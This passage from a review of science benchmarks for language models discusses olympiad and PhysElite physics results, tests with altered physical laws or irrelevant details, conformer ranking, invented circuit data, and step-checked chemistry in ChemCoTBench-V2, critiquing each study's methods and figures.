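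Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods with four models on four exams, and interleaving scored higher in all 16 comparisons. On the 2025 IPhO paper, the average gain was 3.4 points out of 30. On the other three exams, gains ranged from half a point out of 60 (GPT-5.5 in chemistry) to 60 points out of 320 (Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Chinese physics olympiad). The same model's score can differ by two or three points between runs, so any single gain might be luck, but gains in all 16 comparisons would be very unlikely if the method made no difference.

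Interleaving leaves every earlier mistake in place, so it does not stop errors from spreading. The gain most likely comes from the model doing more work on a part when it has only that part to answer. If so, some apparent failures to sustain a long derivation come from spreading effort too thinly, and a one-shot score understates what the model can do on each part. This explanation fits the decline that Sinha and colleagues found on error-free running totals. The first thing to check would be how much working each method produced, which Zhao and colleagues do not report.

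### What the markers noticed

The physics and chemistry medallists commented on 410 of the 525 items they marked. In physics, the typical failure was a wrong approximation or definition near the start that the model carried through the later parts. In one 2025 IPhO problem, GPT-5 failed to notice that a total force in a coupled mechanical system stays constant. It scored zero on two parts, and its later equations were consistent with each other but did not describe the situation in the problem. Interleaving did not fix these setup errors, because the model kept using a wrong picture of the problem once it had settled on one.

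In chemistry, models often gave the correct name and general course of a reaction but did not apply it correctly to the specific molecule. One IChO question concerned an aldol reaction, a standard way of joining two carbon fragments. Gemini 3.5 Flash fluently described the accepted mechanism, but for a generic starting material, and put several groups of atoms in the wrong positions. The judge gave it 0 of 15 points for that step and 0 of 4 for the product. In another question, a medallist found Gemini 2.5 Pro's reaction logic partly reasonable but gave no marks for three products because the model had drawn them with two fused rings instead of three. Across all the chemistry papers, models earned 78.4% of the points in physical chemistry, which is mostly calculation, and 34.7% in stereochemistry, which concerns the arrangement of atoms in space.

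A program marked the biology answers, so there are no medallists' comments. Models often lost points when they had to judge several statements against the same experiment. One question gives the results of depriving single-celled algae of various nutrients and asks whether each of five statements is true. Six strong models averaged 2.83 right out of five, while random guessing would average 2.5. Another question asks models to match four hypotheses about how guppies choose mates to four experimental designs, and several models swapped two of the controls. Models earned 91.4% of the points in biochemistry and 64.3% on questions about experimental data, though the second figure rests on only 14 marked answers.

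### Problems from students' training materials

*PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger and less polished test. It contains 11,586 physics problems from the textbooks, past papers and handouts that fifteen prize-winning students in China used for olympiad training. Each problem comes with at least one diagram, a worked solution and a difficulty rating from 1 to 7. Eighteen models attempted the problems in Chinese and in English, without a calculator or code.

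Three LLM judges mark every response, and the study averages their marks. For the answer score, the final result must match the reference, and a problem with several parts counts as correct only if every part is right. For the process score, each judge divides the model's own solution into steps and gives each step 1, ½ or 0. Marking the model's own steps avoids the problem EngChain has with valid alternative solutions.

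| Solver | Answer score | Process score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.2 | 33.7% | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.8% | 41.4% |
| Trained students | 48.5% | 65.2% |

Two or three students attempted each problem and the team kept the best result, whereas the models' scores are averages. With three students per problem, the students' combined 48.5% would imply an individual success rate of about 20% if their successes were unrelated, or 48.5% if they always succeeded on the same problems. Grok-4.2's 33.7% lies between these rates, so it is unclear whether a typical trained student would beat it.

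### Where solutions first go wrong

One of the problems shows how the marking works. It gives the spectrum of light that passes through a thin film on glass and asks for the film's thickness. Light bouncing inside the film produces evenly spaced peaks in the spectrum. With n for the film's refractive index, c for the speed of light and Δν for the spacing between peaks, the thickness is

d = c / (2nΔν)

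Claude Opus 4.6 identified the effect and derived this formula in three steps, scoring 1 for each. Then it misread the graph, taking the spacing as 10 terahertz when it is about 2.35, and scored 0 for that step. It got ½ for putting the wrong spacing correctly into the formula. Its answer was 11.5 micrometres, against a reference of about 50, so its answer score is 0. Its process score is 0.70.

Xu and colleagues define the first-error index as the position of the earliest step that gets less than full credit, which is 4 in this example. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.48, while weaker open models averaged about 1.4. The index reflects how often steps fail, but a low average is little evidence that models struggle most with setting up the problem, because a solver with no weak spot can have almost the same average. The three graded solutions printed in the study have five or six steps. A solver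 that gets each of five steps right 76.5% of the time will make its first mistake at step 2.48 on average, counting only solutions that contain a mistake.

The better evidence on that comes from 100 wrong answers by Claude Opus 4.6, which Xu and colleagues sorted by cause. In 31% the model had misread the physical situation, in 25% it had chosen a wrong law or used one outside its conditions, and in 8% it had misjudged the geometry or a figure. Together these setup errors make up about two thirds of the sample. Algebra accounted for 18%, unfinished solutions for 13%, and numerical slips for only 6%, which limits what a calculator alone could repair. (The published shares add up to 101%.)

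Other studies, EngChain among them, found a similar split. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which uses graduate-level problems on solids and liquids, attributed 51.6% of the errors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning version to misused concepts or models, although GPT-4o did the sorting. In PhysElite, however, giving six models a written hint about the solution changed their answer scores by between −0.5 and +0.3 points. If most failures lie in the setup, a good hint should help more than that, so either the hints were vague or something else kept the scores down.

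### Near-perfect and very low scores in the same month

Both sets of results are for olympiad physics, but they differ by a factor of almost three. The choice of models explains little of this gap. *P1-VL* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 25.2 out of 30 (84%) on the 2025 IPhO paper and GPT-5.2 scored 22.3 (74%). On PhysElite, the same two models scored 21.8% and 24.0%.

The marking rule accounts for more of the gap. A model that has an independent 85% chance of getting each part right will get all eight parts of an eight-part problem right only 27% of the time. An all-or-nothing rule could therefore produce the whole gap in principle, but Gemini 3 Pro scored only 41.4% even on the process score, which gives credit for partial work. Process scores and olympiad points measure different things, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that the rule explains about 20 of the 62 points between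 84% and 21.8%.

The judges' errors are too small to explain the rest. Human experts marked 800 of the PhysElite responses, and the judges' process scores differed from theirs by 0.06 to 0.13 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors are too small even in optics, where the judges were least accurate and which was also one of the models' worst subjects.

Diagrams make problems harder for the models, but not by enough to explain the gap. In HiPhO, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 86% of the marks on plain-text problems and 67% on those where it had to take data from a figure. On a few physics questions that depended on an image, Zhao and colleagues found that models did about as well with the picture (79%) as with a careful description of it (82%). In PhysElite, OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model that received no diagrams, scored 26.2%, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which received them. Perhaps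 many of the problems can be solved without the picture, or the newer models ran with settings that lowered their scores. Xu and colleagues do not state how much reasoning they allowed each model.

Most models did worst on problems of medium difficulty. Four of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored more than ten points higher on the hard problems than on the medium ones, while the students did steadily worse as the problems got harder. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models struggled with unfamiliar problems, because companies train them on competition problems, which the hard ones resemble, but not on everyday training exercises. That is plausible, and the near-perfect scores on the 2026 IPhO paper don't contradict it, since new contest questions still follow a familiar style. But Xu and colleagues didn't test the idea directly, and they define "medium" inconsistently, as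 ratings 4 to 5 in one place and 3 to 5 in another. One way to test it would be to run the same models on new olympiad-style problems, such as those that medallists and national team coaches wrote for *FrontierScience* (2026).

Faulty reference answers could also produce this odd result. Official contests check their solutions carefully, but training handouts may be checked less carefully, so the medium problems may contain more wrong answers. The students' steady decline is evidence against this, unless they had learned the handouts' conventions along with the physics. Xu and colleagues audited 800 problems for transcription, translation, labels and gaps in the solutions, and found no faults in the solution steps, but they did not solve the problems again themselves.

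Two of the six sample problems that they print in full have visible faults. One asks the solver to build a spectrometer from a compact disc and take measurements with it, which no language model could do from a written question. The other is about a laser beam pushing on a small glass prism whose tip is a distance y₀ from the centre of the beam. For the sideways force, the printed reference answer is

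F = −(hwI₀/c) · y₀ · (1 − y₀/2h) · sin θ

Here h is half the prism's base, w its width, I₀ the beam's greatest intensity, c the speed of light and θ the angle through which the prism bends the light. The reference formula has the wrong units, because hwI₀/c is already a force and multiplying it by the length y₀ gives newton-metres. The correct derivation gives y₀/2h in place of y₀, and the reference solution's later figure for the laser's power, 33.2 watts, agrees with this correction. A model that derived the force correctly would not match the reference, although a judge that read the full solution might still accept the model's answer.

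Six samples are too few to show how common such faults are. The students' best answers matched the reference on 48.5% of the problems, so wrong references can't affect much more than half of them, but the effect could still be large. Physicists could find out how much of the remaining gap comes from model errors by working through a few hundred PhysElite problems that every strong model got wrong, as the Yale-led team did for HLE-Physics.

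## Physics problems with altered laws, cues or wording

Frontier models earn nearly full marks on olympiad exams, but new olympiad questions are similar in style to the many problems models have already read, so some of the correct answers may come from remembered solutions. Testers can check for this by altering a problem so that the remembered solution and correct physical reasoning give different answers.

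When a tester alters a physical law, a model's answer should change as the new law requires, but it should stay the same when only the wording or an irrelevant detail changes. Changing only the numbers, as Zhao and colleagues did with older olympiad problems, rules out a memorised answer but not a memorised formula.

### A stone in uneven gravity

Suppose gravity is 10 m/s² at the ground and grows steadily with height, reaching 20 m/s² at 100 m. How long does a stone dropped from 100 m take to reach the ground?

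The remembered formula, t = √(2H/g), gives 4.47 seconds for a height H of 100 m and a g of 10 m/s². It assumes constant gravity, so it doesn't apply here. Gravity at height h is now g₀(1 + h/L), where g₀ is 10 m/s² and L is 100 m. Let u = h + L, the stone's height above a point 100 m below the ground. Its acceleration is then −(g₀/L)u. A weight on a spring obeys the same equation, so u follows a cosine, and the stone lands when u has fallen from L + H to L:

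t = √(L/g₀) × arccos[L/(L + H)] = √10 × π/3 = 3.31 seconds

As a check, this turns back into the remembered formula when L is very large and gravity hardly changes with height.

Different wrong answers point to different failures. A solver who answers 4.47 seconds has ignored the new law and used the usual constant gravity. One who answers 3.65 seconds has noticed the new law but wrongly put the average gravity of 15 m/s² into the old formula. The average gives the correct landing speed, but the stone spends most of its time near the top, where gravity is strongest, so it lands sooner. A solver who misreads the law and lets gravity weaken with height will get more than 4.47 seconds.

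*Better Think Thrice* (2026) gives a reason to expect models to answer altered questions as if nothing had changed. Models train on questions with their ordinary premises, so they learn those answers and never see the answers under a changed premise. Song and colleagues include a programming example in which a Python program begins by swapping the names of two built-in functions, and models tend to continue it as if the names still had their usual meanings.

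### Three worlds with different laws

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, made the test harder by never stating the altered law. The study, from July 2026, ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five times each in three imaginary worlds:

- In the F = mv world, a push sets an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so a block stops the instant the push ends.
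- The Aristotelian world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because it belongs above.
- In Decay World, every quantity that an observer measures directly shrinks by 1% a second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of sealed water and the spin of a top.

The model read 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and had to infer the rules behind them without using words such as "mass" and "energy", even to say that they did not apply. It then restated the rules precisely enough for someone else to use, predicted what would happen in five new situations, and checked its work for mistakes. Each step ran in a fresh session that received only the text of earlier answers.

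A Claude model and a GPT model graded the answers against criteria that Zhang had fixed in advance. If the two disagreed on more than a quarter of the answers for a world, a human auditor settled the disputes. Disagreement exceeded that threshold in all three worlds, and neither judge was reliably better. In the first audited rounds, the auditor sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes about the Aristotelian world, but with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 about the F = mv world.

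| World | Inferred the rules | Predicted every new situation | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 7 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The last column gives the main score, which also requires a sound restatement of the rules and, except in Decay World, a tidy rule set without repetition.

The headline score for the F = mv world understates what the models could do. In three trials GPT-5.5 got all the physics right and failed only because its list of rules was badly organised. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to infer the rules in four of its five trials, and Zhang says that it fell back on F = ma. Yet in three of those four it predicted every new situation correctly, which a solver using F = ma could not have done. For example, a stone dropped from a tower twice as tall takes twice as long to fall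 in this world, but only 41% longer under ordinary gravity. One possible explanation is that a rule set fails the criteria if it attributes the steady speeds to hidden resistance, an idea left over from ordinary physics that nevertheless leads to the same predictions.

Some of the Aristotelian failures are also doubtful. Claude Opus 4.7 failed one trial after predicting that a feather would fall in a chamber without air. The expected answer was that no such chamber can exist, because Aristotle rejected the vacuum. None of the twelve observations implies this, so to that extent the test measures recall of Aristotle's views.

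Decay World produced the clearest failures. In eight of the 15 trials, the model failed to infer the rules, most often because it did not see that a single rate covered every kind of system. None of the 60 numerical predictions had the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong size. Zhang found that the models usually went wrong by applying the decay to energy. For example, a flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second and loses 1% of its spin rate each second turns at 73 after 100 seconds. Energy depends on the square of the spin rate, so if the wheel lost 1% of its energy each second instead, its spin rate would fall by only about 0.5% a second and it would still turn at 121. The models had already read that a top slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds, which rules out a 1% energy loss.

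A few of the 23 may be defensible. In one question, a marble orbits a heavy sphere at a distance of 1 m, and the expected distance after 60 seconds is 0.55 m. The observations don't include a rate for orbits. A solver who assumes the marble's motion decays by 1% a second, as a sliding object's does, and leaves gravity unchanged gets about 0.30 m. The score of zero also reflects strict marking, because four independent predictions that are each right 62% of the time would all be right in only about two trials out of 15.

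With only five trials per model in each world, the comparisons between models are weak, but the difference between worlds is large enough to interpret. The models could mostly drop F = ma when the observations openly contradicted it. In Decay World they failed both to infer the law and to apply it, and they reverted to ordinary physics in their calculations. Reviewing their own work seldom helped. In 22 of the 30 trials that contained a physics mistake, the model reported no earlier error.

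### Details that should not matter

In November 2026, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar tested whether models ignore irrelevant information in a physics problem (*Confidence Without Cause*, 2026). The problem concerned the kinetic energy of a 2.0 kg object moving at 6.0 m/s, which is 36 J. They added a sentence giving the laboratory's floor area as 10, 20, 40 or 80 m², which does not affect the answer.

The full benchmark has 155 such families, each with four prompts that differ in one detail. In 35 families, the detail is an irrelevant quantity, like the floor area. In 105, it is an unrelated number in the same units as the answer, such as the torque on a separate machine, so checking units does not show that it is irrelevant. In the other 15, the prompts state the same quantity in different ways, such as 200 W and 0.2 kW. For every family, a computer algebra program proved that the change cannot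 affect the answer.

The tests used three open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, all much smaller than frontier models. Mishra and colleagues called a model sensitive to a family if its probability for the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 between the standard prompt and the worst of the other three prompts. Among 140 families, Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive to 50.0%, Llama-3.1-8B to 22.9% and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B to 27.1%. The DeepSeek model is designed to reason before answering, but the test scored it before it wrote any working, so its figure may not apply to its finished answers.

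These percentages count falls in probability, not changed answers. On the floor-area problem, Qwen answered 36.0 joules all four times, though its probability for that answer fell by a factor of 2.8. Mishra and colleagues treat changed answers as a secondary check. They calculated how often the four answers in each family differed, but discuss only individual examples and give no overall rate.

In one example, a force of 20 N acts at 60° on a lever 0.4 m long, so the torque is 0.4 × 20 × sin 60°, or 6.93 N·m. Four versions of the prompt also mention an unconnected wrench, with a torque of 3.5, 6.9, 10 or 14 N·m. Qwen answered 13.86, 6.84, 8 and 8 respectively. It came close to the correct value only when the irrelevant torque was also close to it. Llama answered 8 every time, which is the result of leaving out the sine.

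The same example shows a weakness of the probability measure. Qwen's probability for the correct answer fell more than 20,000-fold when the wrench's torque was 6.9, one of the largest drops in the benchmark. But it had started at about 10⁻²⁰, so Qwen would practically never have given that answer to any of the prompts. The probability may be so low partly because the scored answer has an asterisk between the units where the models write a full stop.

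Mishra and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity could be detected before a model answers. They trained a simple classifier on Qwen's hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. The classifier could tell a sensitive family from a stable one 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor that needs less computation, based on how uncertain Qwen was about the first piece of its answer, was right 73% of the time, and the difference is within chance. On areas of physics left out of its training, the classifier did no better than one trained on shuffled labels. Switching off four small components of Qwen removed the sensitivity on a panel of 20 families without lowering accuracy on 40 others, but the same procedure had no reliable effect in the other two models.

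The algebra proves that a detail cannot change the answer, but not that a physicist reading the problem would see the detail as irrelevant. A human check of this was still only planned when the study came out. The study mainly shows that the models fail to drop the habit of letting any number in the prompt affect the answer. In the torque problem, both models also failed to apply the law.

### Ranking molecular shapes from coordinates

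A molecule can take many shapes, called conformers, without breaking any bonds, because parts of it rotate about the bonds that join them. Each conformer has its own energy, and the most stable has the lowest. In *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models Is Shaped by Human Language*, Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models to rank conformers of 27 molecules by stability, 30 at a time, using only the positions of the atoms. The models had no tools and were not given the molecules' names. The reference order came from quantum-chemical calculations.

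The score is the share of pairs of shapes put in the right order minus the share put in the wrong order, counting only pairs whose energies differ clearly. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random. The standard of comparison is MMFF94, a force field from 1996. A force field is a formula that adds up the energy from stretching, bending and twisting bonds and from forces between atoms that are not bonded to each other.

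| Method | Year | All clear pairs | Pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFF94 force field | 1996 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| GFN-FF force field | 2020 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| UFF force field | 1992 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Counting hydrogen bonds | – | 0.16 | 0.00 |

GPT-6 Astra's 0.67 means it ordered about 83% of the pairs correctly, compared with 96% for MMFF94. The comparison slightly favours MMFF94, which was given the bonds between atoms, while the models had to infer them. Most models from 2024 and early 2025 ranked the shapes almost at random.

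Memorised energies do not seem to explain the newer models' success. Semakin and colleagues rotated every set of coordinates, and 13 models gave inaccurate answers when asked to recall or estimate energies directly. The test also included two molecules whose shapes were not in public data. On one, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.62 and the MMFF94 force field scored 0.67.

The misleading cue was the number of hydrogen bonds. A hydrogen bond is a weak attraction between a hydrogen atom attached to an oxygen or nitrogen and another oxygen or nitrogen nearby, and it usually makes a molecule's shape more stable. In 805 of the pairs, one shape had more hydrogen bonds than the other. That shape was the more stable one in 715 pairs, and many recent models ordered these almost perfectly. In the other 90 pairs it was less stable, because strain elsewhere in the molecule outweighed the extra bonds. GPT-6 Astra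 got only about one in seven of these right, a score of −0.72. The 90 pairs come from 11 molecules, so the exact score is uncertain, but it is far below chance.

In their written explanations, the models often identified the strain and even measured it, but gave it too little weight. Semakin and colleagues conclude that the models have inherited the concepts that chemists find easy to put into words. Chemists write a great deal about hydrogen bonds and much less about the combined effect of many small strains. The researchers compare this to linguistic relativity, the hypothesis that the language people speak shapes how they think.

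Their evidence fits that conclusion but does not establish it, because difficulty with arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Checking for a hydrogen bond takes a few distances and an angle, whereas adding up the forces between all 300 pairs of atoms in a 25-atom molecule, for 30 shapes, takes about 9,000 distances, without a calculator. More expensive models also ranked the shapes better, which could mean that more computation helps, although prices differ between companies. Repeating the test with a code interpreter would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the models can name the relevant effects but get their sizes wrong, and in the 90 misleading pairs they fail to drop a rule of thumb.

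### Invented measurements and Ohm's law

Under Ohm's law, the voltage across a resistor equals the current through it times its resistance. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, used this law to examine measurements made up by a model. They asked a model described only as "GPT-5.2 class" to write programs that produce voltage and current readings from a short circuit. One prompt gave only the nominal voltages and currents, and another gave the full laboratory procedure, including the diodes that limit the voltage and the sensor that reads the current. They compared both sets of data with readings from a real circuit.

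The invented data from the shorter prompt fit Ohm's law too closely. They departed from it by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, no more than a computer's rounding error, while the real readings departed from it by about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms. To look real, the voltage and the current each need their own random error. For example, if a short circuit has a resistance of 0.1 ohms and carries 0.500 amperes, the true voltage is 0.0500 volts. Two instruments that are each 1% off might read 0.505 amperes and 0.0495 volts, which gives 0.098 ohms. A program that invents the reading of 0.505 amperes and multiplies it by 0.1 gets 0.0505 volts, so the resistance always comes out at exactly 0.1 ohms.

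The longer prompt did not fix the data. All the voltages stayed below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect, and the readings contained extreme outliers. Asking for numbers directly instead of a program also produced unrealistic results.

A physics problem contains the information that fixes its answer, and a solver can leave out measurement errors. Inventing realistic data requires knowing how large those errors are and how they vary over time. No law of circuits determines this, and the shorter prompt did not include it. A physicist who had never seen the apparatus could not have supplied it either. The perfect agreement with Ohm's law looks more like a habit from textbook exercises, where the law holds exactly, than ignorance of the law. The data from the longer prompt do show a failure to apply the information about the diodes in that prompt.

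Kimuya and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that no current type of language model can produce valid data for situations unlike those in its training text, however large the model or good the prompt. Evidence from one type of model and one circuit cannot support this. A few lines of code can give the voltage and current separate random errors, and the study does not show that a model would fail to write that code if asked. The researchers also require anyone who claims that a model has passed this limit to show that its architecture has changed, so success at such a task would not by itself count against their conclusion. The F = mv results are some evidence against the conclusion, since frontier models made correct predictions under a law that contradicts nearly all their training text about motion.

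## Chemical reasoning checked by rule at each step

A program can check many steps in a chemistry solution, whereas marking a step in a physics solution usually takes a medallist or an LLM judge that can follow the argument. A molecule is a definite set of atoms and bonds, so a program can count both and calculate the electric charge before and after any change. If a solution claims that an edited molecule has 21 atoms, the program can check the claim immediately.

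### Molecules as lines of text

SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters, so a language model can read and write molecules like any other text. Each letter stands for an atom, and neighbouring letters share a bond. The notation leaves out most hydrogen atoms, because the usual number of bonds (four for carbon, two for oxygen) fixes how many hydrogens each atom has. Ethanol is `CCO`. An equals sign marks a double bond and round brackets enclose a branch, so acetic acid is `CC(=O)O`. Two matching digits join a pair of atoms to close a ring, and lower-case letters mark the atoms of an aromatic ring such as benzene, `c1ccccc1`.

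A string can follow all these spelling rules and still fail to describe a possible molecule. `C(C)(C)(C)C` is neopentane, whose central carbon has four neighbours. `C(C)(C)(C)(C)C` has one more branch, which gives the central carbon five bonds, so no such molecule exists. RDKit, an open-source chemistry program, rejects the second string.

Reactions must also conserve atoms. Acetic acid and ethanol react to form ethyl acetate, a common solvent, and water:

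`CC(=O)O` + `CCO` → `CC(=O)OCC` + `O`

The left side is C₂H₄O₂ and C₂H₆O, for a total of four carbons, ten hydrogens and three oxygens. The right side is C₄H₈O₂ and H₂O, with the same totals. Counting atoms catches the error if a solver forgets the water, but not if the solver writes methyl propanoate, `CCC(=O)OC`, as the product, because that molecule has the same atoms as ethyl acetate in a different arrangement.

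Matching letters is not enough to read a SMILES string. In aspirin, `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, the two ring carbons that carry the side groups are neighbours in the molecule, but four other atoms separate them in the string, so a reader has to use the digits to rebuild the ring. A molecule can also be written as many different strings. For example, `CCO`, `OCC` and `C(C)O` are all ethanol. The Pistoia Alliance's *LSAIE Seminar Review 25Mar2026* (2026) describes a March 2026 seminar at which the Oxford researcher Nicholas Runcie recalled the accepted view of a few years earlier, that language models could neither read SMILES nor reliably count atoms.

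### Templates that expose each step

*From Answers to States* (Guo, Li and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ChemCoTBench-V2, a benchmark that marks the steps of a solution by rule. It has 5,620 problems in 18 tasks. In 1,500 problems, a model reads a molecule's structure, for instance by counting its rings. In 900 it edits a molecule at a specified place, and in 1,020 it alters a molecule to improve a property. The other 2,200 concern reactions. The paper tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5 Plus as reasoning models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.1, Doubao-2Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning.

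The models had to write their working in a template with a fixed field for each step. To design the templates, the researchers collected free-form solutions, used a language model to summarise the recurring fields, and had chemists remove any that a program could not check.

Suppose a model uses a template to replace the bromine in bromobenzene, `Brc1ccccc1`, with a benzene ring. The template requires it to name the atom where the change happens, the group being removed and the group being added, and then to count the heavy atoms (all atoms except hydrogen) in each group, 1 for bromine and 6 for the ring. Next the model writes the product, `c1ccccc1-c1ccccc1`. Finally, it compares the totals before and after the edit. The molecule goes from 7 heavy atoms to 7 − 1 + 6 = 12, and from one ring to two.

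The benchmark scores each solution separately on its final answer, its form and its steps. The form score checks that every field is present, legal and consistent with the others, but does not test the chemistry. Two checks score the steps. The rule check uses RDKit to test whether the strings describe possible molecules and whether the counts are right, and the reference check compares the model's fields with those of a worked reference solution. Both checks are all-or-nothing, so one wrong ring count fails the whole solution.

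### The right product with the wrong reaction type

In the example Guo and colleagues give, Qwen3.5 Plus correctly predicts the product of a reaction and passes every check of form, but its reaction type at the second step differs from the reference. A benchmark that graded only final answers would have given it full credit.

The ethyl acetate reaction shows why the reaction type can matter. The reaction is an acylation: the ethanol's oxygen attacks the acid, and the acid loses its OH group, which ends up in the water. A solver might instead class it as an alkylation, in which the acid's oxygen attacks the ethanol and the ethanol loses its OH group. Both routes give ethyl acetate and water, and the atoms balance in both. But some alcohols have left- and right-handed forms that differ at the carbon holding the OH group. Acylation preserves the handedness of that carbon, while an alkylation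 of this kind usually reverses it, so a solver with the wrong type would predict the wrong form of the product.

On the benchmark's questions that ask for a reaction's main product, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 70% of the time but agreed with the reference at every step only 50% of the time. So on at least 20% of these questions, it gave the right product but failed at least one step.

Some of these failures may be disagreements about labels. For one task, the benchmark's list of reaction classes includes both "acylation" and "protection". Chemists often protect a nitrogen atom temporarily by attaching a Boc group, and that reaction belongs to both classes. A model that chose one label when the benchmark expected the other would fail the step even though its chemistry was correct.

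### Where the steps fail

The models nearly always followed the templates, averaging at least 0.97 for form in every group of tasks, but their scores for the steps were much lower. The figures below are averages over the eight models.

| Task | Right answer | Passed every rule check | Matched the reference throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a group | 80% | 61% | 51% |
| Delete a group | 89% | 66% | 61% |
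| Substitute a group | 68% | 68% | 51% |
| Decide whether two strings are the same molecule | 87% | 30% | 30% |
| Rank three sets of reaction conditions | 35% | 99% | 12% |

When models counted rings, 67.0% of solutions got the search pattern for the type of ring wrong. Models have to write this pattern in SMARTS, a language for finding parts of molecules, so some of these failures may be mistakes in SMARTS rather than in chemistry. The total number of rings was wrong in 50.4% of solutions, and that error is harder to attribute to SMARTS.

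Another task is to identify a molecule's Murcko scaffold, the rings and connecting chains that remain after all the side groups are removed. The check that the scaffold occurs inside the original molecule failed for 73.0% of solutions. A scaffold is part of its molecule by definition, so these answers are wrong however the chemistry is interpreted.

After adding or deleting a group, the models most often got the ring count wrong (in 29.8% of additions and 27.6% of deletions) or the heavy-atom count (17.1% and 16.5%). Guo and colleagues conclude that models can describe a local change but lose track of how it affects the whole molecule. The medallists who marked olympiad chemistry saw a similar problem in models that knew a reaction but put its products together wrongly.

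The models varied widely around these averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, passed every rule check on 89% of the scaffold problems, while the other seven models averaged 8%. It also scored 69% on ring counting, compared with 11% for the others. Extended reasoning does not explain the gap, because DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5 Plus also had it and passed almost none of the scaffold problems.

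A model can also fail a step without misunderstanding the problem. GPT-5.2 deleted the right group 85% of the time but passed all the rule checks on only 24% of deletions. Miscounting the atoms in a correctly redrawn molecule is an execution error, which is less serious than choosing the wrong reaction.

Two rows of the table need a different explanation. To decide whether two strings describe the same molecule, the template requires the model to rewrite each one in RDKit's standard spelling, which depends on the program's own procedure for ordering atoms. A chemist could see that `CCO` and `OCC` are both ethanol without knowing which one RDKit uses. If the check requires an exact match, as the study's description suggests, much of the gap between 87% and 30% reflects this convention.

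For reaction conditions, the models ranked three sets of conditions by how much product each would yield. They picked the best set 35% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Their rankings were free of contradictions, which is all the rule check requires. But the models lacked the experimental knowledge to tell which conditions worked, and taking more care over each step would not supply it.

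The reference check has a more obvious fault. In four of the reaction tasks, no model matched the reference on any of 200 questions. On one of the four, which asks for the product of one elementary step in a reaction, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55% of the questions correctly and passed every rule check on 55%, but never matched the reference. When eight models all score zero on steps that lead to right answers, the reference or the matching is more likely at fault than the models. Without these four tasks, the models' average agreement with the reference on reactions rises from 22.6% to about 35%.

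### One goal and two goals

In the optimization tasks, a model must alter a given molecule to improve one or two properties, which a program then estimates. Guo and colleagues report that models met single goals 83.5% of the time for physical and chemical properties and 45.2% of the time for activity against a biological target. With two goals at once, the rates were 9.8% and 6.1%, although they report that the success rate for each goal on its own stayed at about 71%. They interpret the drop as a sign that models cannot handle several linked constraints at once.

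The 71% cannot be right if it describes the same molecules and the same standard of success. A model that meets each of two goals on 71% of the molecules misses each on 29%, so even if the misses never overlap, it must meet both goals on at least 42%. The study gives the figure once, without a table or an explanation of which molecules it covers. The figure also doesn't match either of the single-goal averages or their mean of 64%.

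The detailed results allow a comparison without it. In the table below, LogP measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in oil than in water, drug-likeness scores how closely it resembles known drugs, and DRD2 and GSK3β are proteins it should act on. The last column gives the lowest possible joint rate if the models had met each goal as often in the paired task as they did when it was the only goal.

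| Pair of goals | First alone | Second alone | Both at once | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogP and drug-likeness | 82% | 80% | 16% | 62% |
| Drug-likeness and solubility | 80% | 89% | 13% | 69% |
| DRD2 and LogP | 59% | 82% | 10% | 41% |
| DRD2 and solubility | 59% | 89% | 6.5% | 48% |
| GSK3β and LogP | 39% | 82% | 2% | 21% |
| LogP and solubility | 82% | 89% | 0.5% | 70% |

Every joint rate is far below the minimum, so the models must have met at least one of the goals much less often in the paired tasks than in the single tasks. The two kinds of task use different problems, 120 for each single goal and 50 for each pair, and the paired problems may be harder or judged by a stricter standard.

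Chemistry partly explains the result for the worst pair. A molecule that prefers oil to water usually dissolves poorly in water, and by a common rule of thumb, raising LogP by one unit cuts solubility about tenfold unless the melting point also drops by about 100 °C. A good medicinal chemist would struggle with that task too. Drug-likeness and solubility do not usually conflict in this way, yet the models met both goals only 13% of the time. This result is better evidence for the researchers' explanation, though it can't show how much of the drop comes from the second goal.

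Of the steps checked, models did worst on a yes-or-no question about whether the edit had preserved the molecule's scaffold. They got it wrong in 73.0% to 83.2% of cases, whereas random guessing would be wrong about half the time. Either the models routinely answered that they had kept a scaffold they had changed, or they interpreted the question differently from how the program scored it.

### Valid alternatives and the cost of a template

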